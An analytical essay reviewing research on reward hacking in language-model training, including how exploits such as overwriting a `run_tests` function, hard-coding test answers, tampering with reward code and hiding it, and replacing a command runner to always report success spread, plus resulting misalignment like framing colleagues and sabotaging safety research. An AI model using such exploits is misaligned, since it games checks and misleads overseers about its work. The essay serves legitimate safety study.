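In the earlier example, with 256 rollouts per step, making a one-in-a-million exploit 1,000 times more likely cut the average wait from about 3,900 steps to about 4. Rewarding a neighboring behavior would have the same effect if it added 6.9 to the exploit's log-odds, since e^6.9 is about 1,000. If transfer were a fifth as strong, it would add 1.38, making the exploit about four times more likely and leaving an average wait of almost 1,000 steps.

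| Added to log-odds | Times likelier | Average wait (steps) | Chance of appearing in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,900 | 23% |
| 1.38 | 4 | 980 | 64% |
| 2.2 | 9 | 430 | 90% |
| 3.45 | 32 | 120 | Over 99% |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | 4 | Over 99% |

The result is so sensitive to the strength of transfer because the effect compounds. A gain of 0.0069 in log-odds per step makes the exploit only 0.7% more likely at each step, but about 1,000 times more likely after 1,000 steps. At a fifth of that rate, it becomes only about four times more likely. Weak transfer still raises the chance of seeing the exploit in 1,000 steps from 23% to 64%. But if the exploit must appear 35 times before the model learns it, roughly the number that gave even odds in the text game, that takes about 140 steps with strong transfer and about 34,000 with weak transfer.

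Rewarding one neighbor is unlikely to raise the exploit's log-odds by 6.9. A behavior that goes from 3% to 97% of rollouts gains about that much itself, so the exploit's log-odds would have to rise as much as the neighbor's. Once the neighbor appears in nearly every rollout, its advantage is close to zero, and further training adds little. Several neighbors could produce the full gain together, because gains in log-odds add up. Five that each contribute 1.38 would make the exploit 1,000 times more likely, provided that nothing else in training makes it less likely.

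At least one study has measured transfer between exploits of less than 6.9 in log-odds. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. These are gains of about 0.9 and 2.2 in log-odds. A gain of 2.2 would cut the wait for the one-in-a-million exploit to about 430 steps. But both behaviors were already fairly common, and a much rarer exploit might respond more or less strongly.

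### Shared meaning or shared wording

Two gradients can also overlap because the outputs look alike. Special-cased programs and patches both contain `if` statements that return constants, so training on one could make the other more likely even if the model has no concept of cheating a test. Transfer would then depend on wording and format, so training on patches would not make a different-looking exploit more likely, even if the idea behind it were similar.

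Some of the evidence supports this objection. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, even when their meanings differed greatly. Kowal and colleagues review earlier work on gradient-based methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data. These methods mostly picked out examples with the same words, and simple keyword matching sometimes did just as well. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the resulting misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

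The problem may be smaller in larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) looked for the training texts that most influenced a conversation in which an AI assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared few words with the conversation but were related to it more abstractly.

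Gradients can also reveal cheating that is hard to see in the text. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied models that copied a leaked answer while writing plausible reasoning. They sorted rollouts into two clusters by gradient, then labeled each cluster by inspecting a few examples. On programming problems, this method scored about 80% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while a language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. But each test involved only one loophole, so the results don't show whether different exploits have similar gradients.

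Gradients may depend on properties of training examples that don't match any simple description. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used gradient scores to identify examples that made misalignment more or less common after retraining, but the researchers couldn't work out what the influential examples had in common. Choosing examples by how wrong and assertive they were didn't work as well.

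Format alone can't explain emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers to the same kinds of questions, and it did not become misaligned. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests that bad content is necessary and that format affects how far its influence spreads. Neither team tested transfer from one exploit to another.

To test whether transfer depends on meaning or wording, an experiment would have to vary the two separately. Researchers would reward one group of models for patches that use `if` statements to get a faulty program past its tests. They would reward a second group for legitimate programs that look the same, such as one that uses a chain of `if` statements to turn a month's number into its name. They would then measure two forms of special-casing that were equally rare before training: the usual `if` statements,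 and a data file of stored answers that the program reads. If transfer depends on meaning, both forms should become more common in the first group and neither should in the second. If it depends on wording, both groups should special-case more often with `if` statements, and stored answers should stay as rare as they were.

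## Exploits that spread without being rewarded themselves

The reply's third premise is that training often rewards behavior similar to an exploit, and its fourth is that this can make the exploit common enough to appear in rollouts. A trainer can test both by rewarding the similar behavior, withholding reward from the exploit, and checking whether the exploit spreads anyway. Researchers have come close to this in at least three experiments. One team removed every successful exploit from training while a similar behavior kept earning reward. Another trained a model only on honest solutions whose reasoning sometimes included thoughts of cheating. Anthropic rewarded flattery and other mild exploits, then gave the model a chance to rewrite the code that set its reward.

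### Overwriting the test function

In *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming. Each prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. It didn't show the function or mention that the model could replace it. But if the model's answer defined a function with the same name, Python ran the model's version instead of the real one, so an answer that included these two lines would pass whatever the rest of the code did:

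```python
def run_tests():
    pass
```

Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it exploited it successfully on about 79% of new problems. On another 14%, it overwrote the tests even though its code was correct.

That rise can be explained without transfer. Each step used 256 rollouts, so a behavior with a rate of 0.09% appears about once every four steps. The rewarded word "Tuesday" was about as rare in Prime Intellect's stories, and it still spread.

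The model learned to redefine whatever function the prompt named as the evaluator, not just to repeat a fixed piece of text. The function was always called `run_tests` in training, but the researchers used other names, such as `verify_answer`, in the tests of the finished model that produced the 79% figure. The model's replacement functions also varied. Some did nothing, some checked only the examples in the problem, and some contained wrong answers that matched the model's own wrong solution.

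It is less clear that the model treated this as cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the experiment with ten runs of 400 steps. Around the time hacking began to rise sharply, the model remarked in 37% of the exploits that the test function was optional or a placeholder, and in 42% it admitted that the code was broken, unfinished or inefficient. A programmer might write the same remarks next to an honest stub. In one run of the earlier study, the prompt explained that the function checks test cases and raises an error if any fail, and the model trained with that prompt used the exploit only about 21% of the time. Some of the original 79% may therefore reflect confusion about what the function was for, although a single run is weak evidence.

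### What screening leaves in

The researchers classified each rollout by whether its code really solved the problem and whether it overwrote the tests:

| | Code solves the problem | Code doesn't solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tests alone | Correct | Incorrect |
| Overwrites the tests | Correct, with an overwrite | Full exploit if the code passes the model's own tests, otherwise a failed attempt |

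They then tried screening, which drops every full exploit from the update. A dropped rollout has no advantage of its own and doesn't count toward its group's average. They knew which rollouts to drop because they could run the real tests separately. No full exploit earned reward, but after training the model still produced them in 0.9% of its answers. Wong and colleagues found that hacking broke out in four of the ten longer runs despite the same perfect screening. In the earlier study, by contrast, the rate stayed near zero when full exploits remained in the update and received a penalty as large as the reward for passing.

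Wong and colleagues explain that screening never teaches the model that the exploit is bad, and that it doesn't remove failed attempts or correct answers that overwrite the tests. In one of the runs where hacking broke out, these two kinds of answer came to make up most of what remained in training.

A short calculation suggests that screening also rewards overwriting. Suppose the model solves a fraction h of problems whether or not it overwrites the tests, and that its own tests accept wrong code with probability s. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. While overwriting is rare, the group's average is about h. Without screening, answers that overwrite the tests earn h + (1 − h)s on average, which exceeds the group's average by

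    (1 − h) · s

With screening, wrong code that passes the model's own tests contributes nothing. A fraction h of the overwriting answers are correct and have an advantage of 1 − h. A fraction (1 − h)(1 − s) are failed attempts and have an advantage of −h. The average push toward overwriting is then

    h(1 − h) − (1 − h)(1 − s)h = h(1 − h) · s

The model solved about 20% of these problems before training. If s is 90%, the two results are 0.72 and 0.144. Screening cuts the push toward overwriting to a fifth. The push is still positive because screening removes most of the overwriting answers with wrong code but none of those with correct code, so overwriting is correlated with success among the answers that remain.

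If the penalty instead cancels the reward for passing, wrong code earns the same with or without an overwrite. Answers that overwrite then earn h on average, like all the others, so training doesn't push the model toward or away from overwriting. This matches what the researchers saw.

Without screening, the push toward overwriting shrinks as problems get easier, as it does for other exploits that compete with honest solutions. Wong and colleagues found something like this. Hacking took over in all runs on the usual problems, but in only 60% of runs on problems the model could already solve about half the time. The takeover also came 70 steps later on average on those easier problems. With screening, the push is largest when h is one half, so easier problems might make hacking more likely to take over. Running the screened experiment on the easier problems would test this.

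If the calculation is right, the experiment gives the reply only modest support. A full exploit combines an overwrite with wrong code. Training directly rewarded the overwrite in answers where the code happened to be right. Once that habit spreads to problems the model can't solve, it produces full exploits almost automatically. With s at 90%, a model that always overwrote the tests and solved 20% of the problems would produce full exploits in 72% of its answers. The habit only has to transfer from one problem to another, and the rewarded answers already contain the key lines of the exploit word for word. They also share its meaning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared wording from that of shared meaning.

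A correct answer with an overwrite is a stepping stone to the full exploit, so generalization didn't replace the stepping stone here. The screen didn't remove these answers because the researchers had defined an exploit as an answer that passed only because of the overwrite. Without screening, some runs went through the same sequence. Late in training, correct answers with overwrites gave way to full exploits, presumably because solving the problem no longer earned any extra reward.

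A more demanding experiment would screen out every answer that overwrites the tests, whether or not its code works. Deng and colleagues labeled answers almost this strictly when they studied the same loophole. They counted a working solution as a hack if its replacement tests were harmful, for example if they would accept a function that always returns 0. If overwriting still spread after the trainer removed every answer that did it, the cause would have to be a behavior that shares less text with overwriting.

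### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, went further and removed all the exploit's code from the training data. Alex Turner also wrote the essay usually cited for the exploration argument. They used programming problems whose prompts included several tests, one of them wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing it.

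The experiment had three steps:

1. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini an extra instruction to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. For each problem, they sampled ten answers and kept one that didn't special-case, if there was one. They used another model to judge the answers, then searched the results by hand and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers.
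3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those answers without the extra instruction, as if it had written them in response to the plain problem.

The fine-tuned model special-cased new problems of the same kind significantly more often than the original did. When Azarbal and colleagues trained on the same honest answers but kept the instruction in the prompts, special-casing became less common, as you would expect.

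The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the code. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning for half of the answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. When asked for the smallest of three numbers, for example, it noticed that an expected answer was wrong, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then returned the true minimum. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious than this. Of ten answers that one researcher picked at random, two were about as suspicious, one was borderline, and seven looked harmless.

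The chance of special-casing can be split into two parts:

    P(special-cases) = P(considers it) × P(does it, having considered it)

Training on these answers should make a model that rarely considers special-casing consider it more often, because it comes up in some of the answers. It should also make a model less likely to go through with the idea, because every answer ends honestly. For example, a model might consider special-casing 5% of the time and go through with it in 40% of those cases, for a total of 2%. If training changes these rates to 30% and 20%, the total rises to 6%. Another model might consider it 80% of the time and go through with it in 60% of those cases, for a total of 48%. Training has little room to raise the first rate in this model, so if it halves the second, the total falls to 24%.

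Results from other models fit this pattern. The team fine-tuned several OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Special-casing became more common in GPT-4o but less common in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had done it often before the training. All of them still special-cased more after this training than after training that kept the instruction in the prompts.

### Whether the reasoning carries the effect

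Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up one of its traits even though nothing in the text seems to express that trait. The instruction to special-case might have left a statistical trace in the honest answers that no reader would notice. Azarbal and colleagues reasoned that such a trace would affect only the model that produced it. Since the answers affected other models too, they concluded that a trace couldn't be the whole explanation. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, so they thought a trace might add to it there.

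That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. In the discussion of the post, one person pointed out that subliminal learning might work between different models for some traits. Several people proposed a more direct test in which the reasoning is deleted and the model is trained on the code alone. One of them guessed that most of the increase would disappear. Another proposed also removing the answers whose reasoning mentioned an intention to pass the tests, and gave an 80% chance that this would at least halve the part of the effect that reaches other models. One of the researchers predicted that if better selection halved the number of answers mentioning tests, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Everyone in this exchange expected the reasoning to matter a good deal, but these were forecasts.

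The post also reports that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much special-casing as "standard training" on only special-cased answers. This result is less striking than it sounds because the standard training kept the instruction in its prompts, so the model could have learned to special-case only when told to. One commenter called the comparison misleading for this reason.

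Turner sees the result as a success for his view of reward, because training strengthened both the honest answers and the way of thinking that led to them. A commenter replied that this combines two claims. Training on a written line of reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more common. It is less certain that training strengthens whatever internal computation produced an answer, since a different computation might be the easiest way to make the same words more likely. The suspicious thoughts in this experiment were written out in the training data, so the result mostly supports the first claim.

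The first claim may be enough to answer the exploration argument, since special-casing is probably rare mainly because models rarely decide to do it. Generalization played a larger role here than in the overwriting experiment, because the training data contained no special-cased programs. But the exploit was easy to elicit, since a short instruction was enough to produce it in 28% of answers.

The method also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the same prompts it answered. Without the extra instruction, suspicious reasoning would have to arise by itself. Azarbal and colleagues wrote that their procedure is "almost certainly not" why leading models hack, and they tested it only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They worried that any training that makes models reason more about hacking could lead to more hacking, however well the grader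 detects it. Changing the prompts in the other direction, known as recontextualization, can remedy this.

### From flattery to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), led by Carson Denison, predates both of these and covers a wider gap between behaviors. The team trained a model in a series of environments, each offering a more serious way to cheat than the last. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete.

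Finally, the team gave the model access to a version of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward. The model could edit this code to raise its own reward, which is called reward tampering. It had never trained in this environment, but it tampered with its reward in 45 out of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In seven of those 45 trials, it also hid the tampering. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tampered in 100,000 trials.

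A count of zero in 100,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. So the training made tampering at least 46 times more likely, a gain of at least 3.8 in log-odds. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, tampering would go from appearing at most once every 130 steps to once every three steps. The fourth premise requires a change of about this size, because at that frequency reward could reinforce the tampering itself. "Tuesday" spread from almost the same starting rate, though the team never went on to reward tampering.

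The model in this experiment moved from flattery to rewriting its own reward through intermediate steps that the researchers had designed and rewarded, though the result is sometimes taken as evidence that a model can make that jump directly. At each stage, the model sometimes cheated in the next environment before it had trained there. A model that had learned to flatter would sometimes alter the checklist, and training could then reward that. A model that had learned to alter checklists would sometimes tamper with its reward, the only step that training did not reward.

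That still weakens the version of the exploration argument that expects stepping stones to resemble each other, like the patches for awkward inputs. Agreeing with someone's politics and editing a reward function have almost nothing in common on the surface, so a developer who looked only for gradual changes in code would miss the connection. A more modest version remains possible, because removing the middle of the chain might still have prevented the end of it. Testing this would require comparing models whose training stopped at different stages, including some trained on flattery alone.

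Anthropic also took a model that had been through the series and trained it against the first link, flattering users. The model then tampered much less often, which suggests that tampering shared something with flattery, since the retraining had nothing to do with code. But it still tampered significantly more often than a model that had never been through the series. Adding training meant to make the model harmless didn't significantly change the rate.

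The conditions also favored tampering. The researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for reasoning, which they said nobody would check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, describes the findings on reward hacking from this and one other study as a "weak positive signal" and notes that such a series of environments may not arise naturally. The scratchpad also makes the results harder to interpret. If the model wrote about how to score well both before flattering a user and before editing its reward, the two behaviors shared some text, and training could have strengthened that reasoning, much as it may have done in GPT-4o-mini.

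### Skipping the steps

Later work suggests that some models don't need such a series to behave similarly. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini learned to game their tasks within a single long prompt, by reflecting on their attempts and trying again. Their weights didn't change, so transfer during training can't explain this. The result supports the first premise, because the models already had the ideas and needed only a few rounds of reflection to use them. It also means that a rate measured from single attempts may understate how easily a model could start using an exploit.

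The fine-tuning study of GPT-4.1, in which training on low-harm hacks led to more harmful ones, included a test closer to a skipped step. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on hacks in tasks without any oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. However, all the tasks had a similar structure, and the starting rate was already high.

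Several of these results can be put on the scale used earlier for transfer:

| Source | Behavior in training | Exploit measured | Before | After | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Correct code with overwritten tests | Full exploits | At most 0.09% | 0.9% | At least 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Flattery, altered checklists and other cheating | Reward tampering | At most 0.003% | 0.14% | At least 3.8 |
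| *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* | Hacks without oversight | Hacks that evade oversight | 23% | 50% | 1.2 |
| *Adversarial Reward Auditing* | Sycophancy | Gaming code tests | 4.2% | 28.3% | 2.2 |

The models, tasks and amounts of training differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The two lower bounds are also calculated as if the measured rates after training were exact. Still, they show that transfer can have a sizable effect on exploits that start out rare, which the experiments on common exploits left uncertain.

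A gain of 3.8 would cut the average wait for a one-in-a-million exploit from 3,900 steps to about 87, well within an ordinary training run. A one-in-a-billion exploit would still take about 87,000 steps. Transfer of the size measured so far can therefore make some rare exploits likely to appear during training, but not arbitrarily rare ones. The gain of 3.8 also came from several rewarded stages, so expecting as much from a single neighbor would be optimistic.

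Transfer between exploits is common in other experiments too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned low-stakes hacks from demonstrations and then hacked in new environments, as in the 2025 study *School of Reward Hacks*. In a 2024 experiment, training that rewarded exploits on four sets of tasks made GPT-3.5 Turbo exploit four new sets 2.6 times as often. However, EleutherAI found that fine-tuning Qwen on some exploits barely increased its unprompted use of others.

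It is also unclear whether conceptual similarity explains these effects. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* trained detectors for three kinds of exploit: sycophancy, gaming code tests, and writing long answers because the grader favors length. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors trained on either sycophancy or length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other. Transfer to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62, which is consistent with code gaming forming a separate cluster in the model's representations. By this measure, code gaming is the least similar of the three, yet training a model on it had the strongest effects on the other exploits.

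The detectors may have missed the features that matter for transfer. Alternatively, training on code may have made the model more likely to exploit graders of any kind, in which case the distance between particular exploits matters less than the reply assumes. Comparing the gradients of the three exploits before training would help decide between these explanations.

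## The same behavior under a different description

A more direct test of whether transfer depends on meaning is to train two models on the same outputs and change only the requests. In one model's training data the outputs betray the user, while in the other's they are what the user asked for. If transfer depends only on the text of the outputs, both models should change in the same way.

### Insecure code for a class

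The best-known version of this test comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered every programming request with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that 20% of its answers were misaligned, or 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

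The original experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material explains the insecure code without any malice on the assistant's part, so training on it does not teach the model to be malicious.

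The second control removed most of the misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some remained and appeared only in prompts that resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they added text about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One answer said that women belong in the kitchen. With the added text, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

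*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on the educational data wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data, but without the broad misalignment. This matters because a model that hadn't learned the narrow habit would have had nothing to generalize. The outputs were identical in both datasets, so their text can't explain why changing the requests removed most of the habit's side effects.

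### Asking for the exploit

Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting. During training, the prompts include an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, and this instruction is left out when the model is used. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

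They also tried it on exploits, training some models on the low-stakes reward hacking examples from *School of Reward Hacks* placed after the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, these models still gamed tasks like the ones in training, but they were much less likely than the others to hard-code answers to realistic programming problems. This may be the most relevant result of its kind for the reply to the exploration argument, because hard-coding answers is itself an exploit, and how far one exploit spread to another depended on how the training prompt described the assistant.

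A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, dealt with special-casing. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, on programming problems where every sample solution hard-coded the answer to the visible test. Some training prompts asked for code that would pass the visible test and fail on everything else. On new problems without such instructions, models trained with them special-cased less often and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same solutions with plain prompts. With two of the four instructions, the fine-tuned models solved more problems than the original model, although every solution in their training data was hard-coded. This was presumably because they had picked up Python syntax and the habit of answering requests.

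The effect seems to depend on what the instruction says, not only on the prompt changing between training and testing. Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any code in C#, and these worked much worse. Tan and colleagues made a closer comparison for the insecure code, using two instructions with nearly the same wording. Stating that the model's code often has a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, while stating only that users often ask for code didn't help.

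### Less to learn, or something different to learn

These results could arise even if the model learns the same concept with either prompt. Fine-tuning on an answer raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. Suppose a model special-cases 1% of the time on a plain request and 80% of the time when told to. The first update from a special-cased example is then proportional to 0.99 with the plain prompt and 0.20 with the instruction. If the same share of each update carries over to other prompts, the instruction cuts the side effects to about a fifth. Tan and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, in which the instruction makes the training data less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

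Wichers and colleagues found some support for it. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training also gave more protection when used in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, Qwen 2 never special-cased before training with any of the instructions, but the same instructions protected it well. The instructions may still have made special-casing more likely, but not common enough to appear in the samples.

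In the insecure-code experiments, the broad misalignment mostly disappeared, but the narrow habit of writing insecure code survived nearly intact. Smaller training updates should have weakened both, so the result is easier to explain if the instruction changed which features the training strengthened. When the prompt already describes the assistant as malicious, the model doesn't need to become more malicious to predict insecure code, but it still has to learn what insecure code looks like.

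Tan and colleagues also tested whether an instruction's effect depends on what the model has learned about it. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers. When the prompt in this second stage was neutral, the model began answering in German as Bob too. When it was "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob, as it did when the training prompt explicitly asked for German. Without the first stage, training on German answers with "You are Alice" made the model answer in German as Bob as well.

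That comparison is a little unfair, since a model that skips the first stage never learns that Bob speaks Spanish. A similar experiment with capital letters gave mixed results. Being Bob worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but being Alice was a weak substitute for a request for capitals.

### Permission to hack during reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, the model usually learns from exploits that someone else wrote. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test with reinforcement learning, using coding environments from Claude's real training. The model learned about several hacks beforehand, either from synthetic documents or from hints in the prompt. Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the hacks without this help, as the exploration argument would predict for exploits that start out rare.

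Models that learned to hack in these environments also became misaligned elsewhere, for example by cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging AI safety research. The team then repeated the training with a prompt saying that hacking was acceptable. The models still hacked, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the instruction reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90% when the models were tested without it. Anthropic has since begun to use this technique, called inoculation, in training Claude.

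Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that only a hack could pass them. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, including whether the model would frame a human colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role. In five runs with a plain prompt, models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those trained with an instruction saying that hacking counted as aligned behavior scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. But inoculation had only a modest effect in the study where Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its test function.

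Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents presented hacking as acceptable, much as the instruction did, but they didn't protect the model. After training on them, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and judged its own hacks more leniently. But once it had learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had received no such message. All the hacking models ended up exploiting the tests nearly 100% of the time, so the difference didn't come from how often they hacked. What a model says about an exploit is evidently a poor guide to what else will change when training rewards the exploit.

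A further experiment by the same pair is better evidence that associations direct transfer. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers favor consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. Teaching the original model to hack barely changed its ethical answers, so there was no sign that it already made this connection. Training it on the documents alone didn't change those answers much either. But when the model read the documents and then learned to hack, it became substantially more consequentialist. The reinforcement learning didn't reward any view of ethics, so the change must have come through the association the documents had created.

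Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice that a model learns in pretraining. They tested only one model, one new association and one old one, so the difference could have other causes. Still, the experiment separates the concept from the rewarded behavior unusually well, because both versions of the model used the same coding environment and the side effects differed according to the documents each was trained on.

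### Open models that hack without turning malicious

Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less successful. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used OLMo and GPT-OSS models, the same hacks and six misalignment tests adapted from Anthropic's. The models hacked consistently whenever the prompt described the hacks, but their misalignment varied widely. The table covers the OLMo runs that learned to hack, but for hints alone it includes only the most misaligned runs.

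| Model | How it learned about the hacks | Average misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Hints in the prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| OLMo 32B | Hints in the prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| OLMo 7B | Documents | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% |
| OLMo 32B | Documents | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% |
| OLMo 7B | Documents and hints | 10.1–14.8% | 44–71% |
| OLMo 32B | Documents and hints | 5.6% | 16% |

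The effect was narrow. In the run that averaged 12.8%, almost 11 of the 12.8 points came from one test, in which the model framed its colleague 65% of the time. The 7B model also became slightly more misaligned after the same training with the hacks disabled, so its increase is harder to attribute to hacking. The GPT-OSS results were also inconsistent, since training with both documents and hints made the 20B model significantly more misaligned and the 120B model significantly less so.

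Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the prompt on OLMo 7B, ranging from asking the model to hack to telling it that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. The inoculation prompts led to the most misalignment on the two tests where misalignment mainly appeared, contrary to Anthropic's result. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because the team did only one run per version and penalized the model for straying from the original model, and they later suspected that this penalty reduced misalignment. There was also so little misalignment to prevent that any benefit would have been hard to see.

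In 2026, another group used reinforcement learning alone, with no documents about hacks. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of programming tasks with loopholes, many of which no single trick could exploit. Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment that the researchers had thought hard to exploit, it replaced the program that ran the commands with one that always reported success.

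The hacking carried over to some new environments, sometimes in ways the researchers hadn't expected. In one environment, the model was supposed to find a way to get extra processors for a timed calculation, but it did the long calculations before the timer started. In others, it tried the first trick it thought of and then gave up. The training produced no misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, but not a general drive for reward or a malicious character.

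This group also tried the opposite of inoculation. They took a model that had already learned to hack, told it that hacking was evil and that it must never do it, and kept rewarding it for hacks. Hacking dropped for a while and then recovered. Results on the misalignment tests hardly changed, although the warning should have been close to the worst possible description if the description of a rewarded act determines what the model learns. One possible reason is that the description may have played little part in producing the hacks, since the model never mentioned the warning in its reasoning. The model had also learned to hack before the warning appeared, which left less for the description to influence.

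It isn't clear why Anthropic's models generalized so much more broadly. Kimi and GPT-OSS can become broadly misaligned, since both did when the same group fine-tuned them on insecure code. Perhaps documents about reward hacking prepare a model to treat many tricks as one trait, but both Anthropic and Golechha et al. also saw some misalignment without them. Several researchers say that earlier attempts to produce misalignment this way failed and were never published, so the published results probably overstate how often it happens.

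These failures matter less to the reply to the exploration argument than they might seem to. The reply requires only that rewarding one exploit makes others more likely, which can happen without the model becoming malicious. The study that used only reinforcement learning supports this weaker claim in some environments, but it also suggests that exploits transfer less broadly than people's descriptions of them would imply. The description "cheats on tests" fit the exploits in every environment of that study, but the models cheated in some environments and hardly tried to in others.

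### Whether the behavior is tied to the prompt

Inoculation might also work because every training example of an exploit comes with the same instruction, so the model learns to use the exploit only when it sees that instruction. The exploit would then disappear in tests without the instruction, even if its meaning to the model had never changed. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that fixed, arbitrary training prompts can produce it. It can also suppress wanted traits. Varying the wording of the instruction sometimes brought those traits back, but often weakened the protection against unwanted ones. They couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalization, and the share seems to depend heavily on the setup.

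Some results do look like this. When Khalifa and colleagues trained two Qwen models on their arithmetic puzzle, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model made no errors. Both models exploited the test nearly every time with that sentence and almost never without it. The sentence doesn't mention cheating, so it's hard to see how it could have made cheating seem more acceptable.

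In a stranger example from Dubiński and colleagues, the wording of a prompt mattered more than its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 personal answers matching Hitler's biography, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. When tested with no instruction, the resulting models almost never said their name was Hitler, whereas models trained without the instruction did so in 31% of answers. When tested with the original instruction, the models trained on it said so nearly every time. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but uses most of the same words.

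But conditionalization can't explain everything. It doesn't explain why the models in Tan and colleagues' experiments kept writing insecure code without the instruction, or why instructions that describe the behavior work so much better than matched ones that don't. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested this explanation on three models with 6.9 billion weights. Strong inoculation cut their misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that asked for the bad trait did better than placebo instructions. Some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present during testing. If training had only tied misalignment to the instruction, all of the misalignment should have returned when the instruction did.

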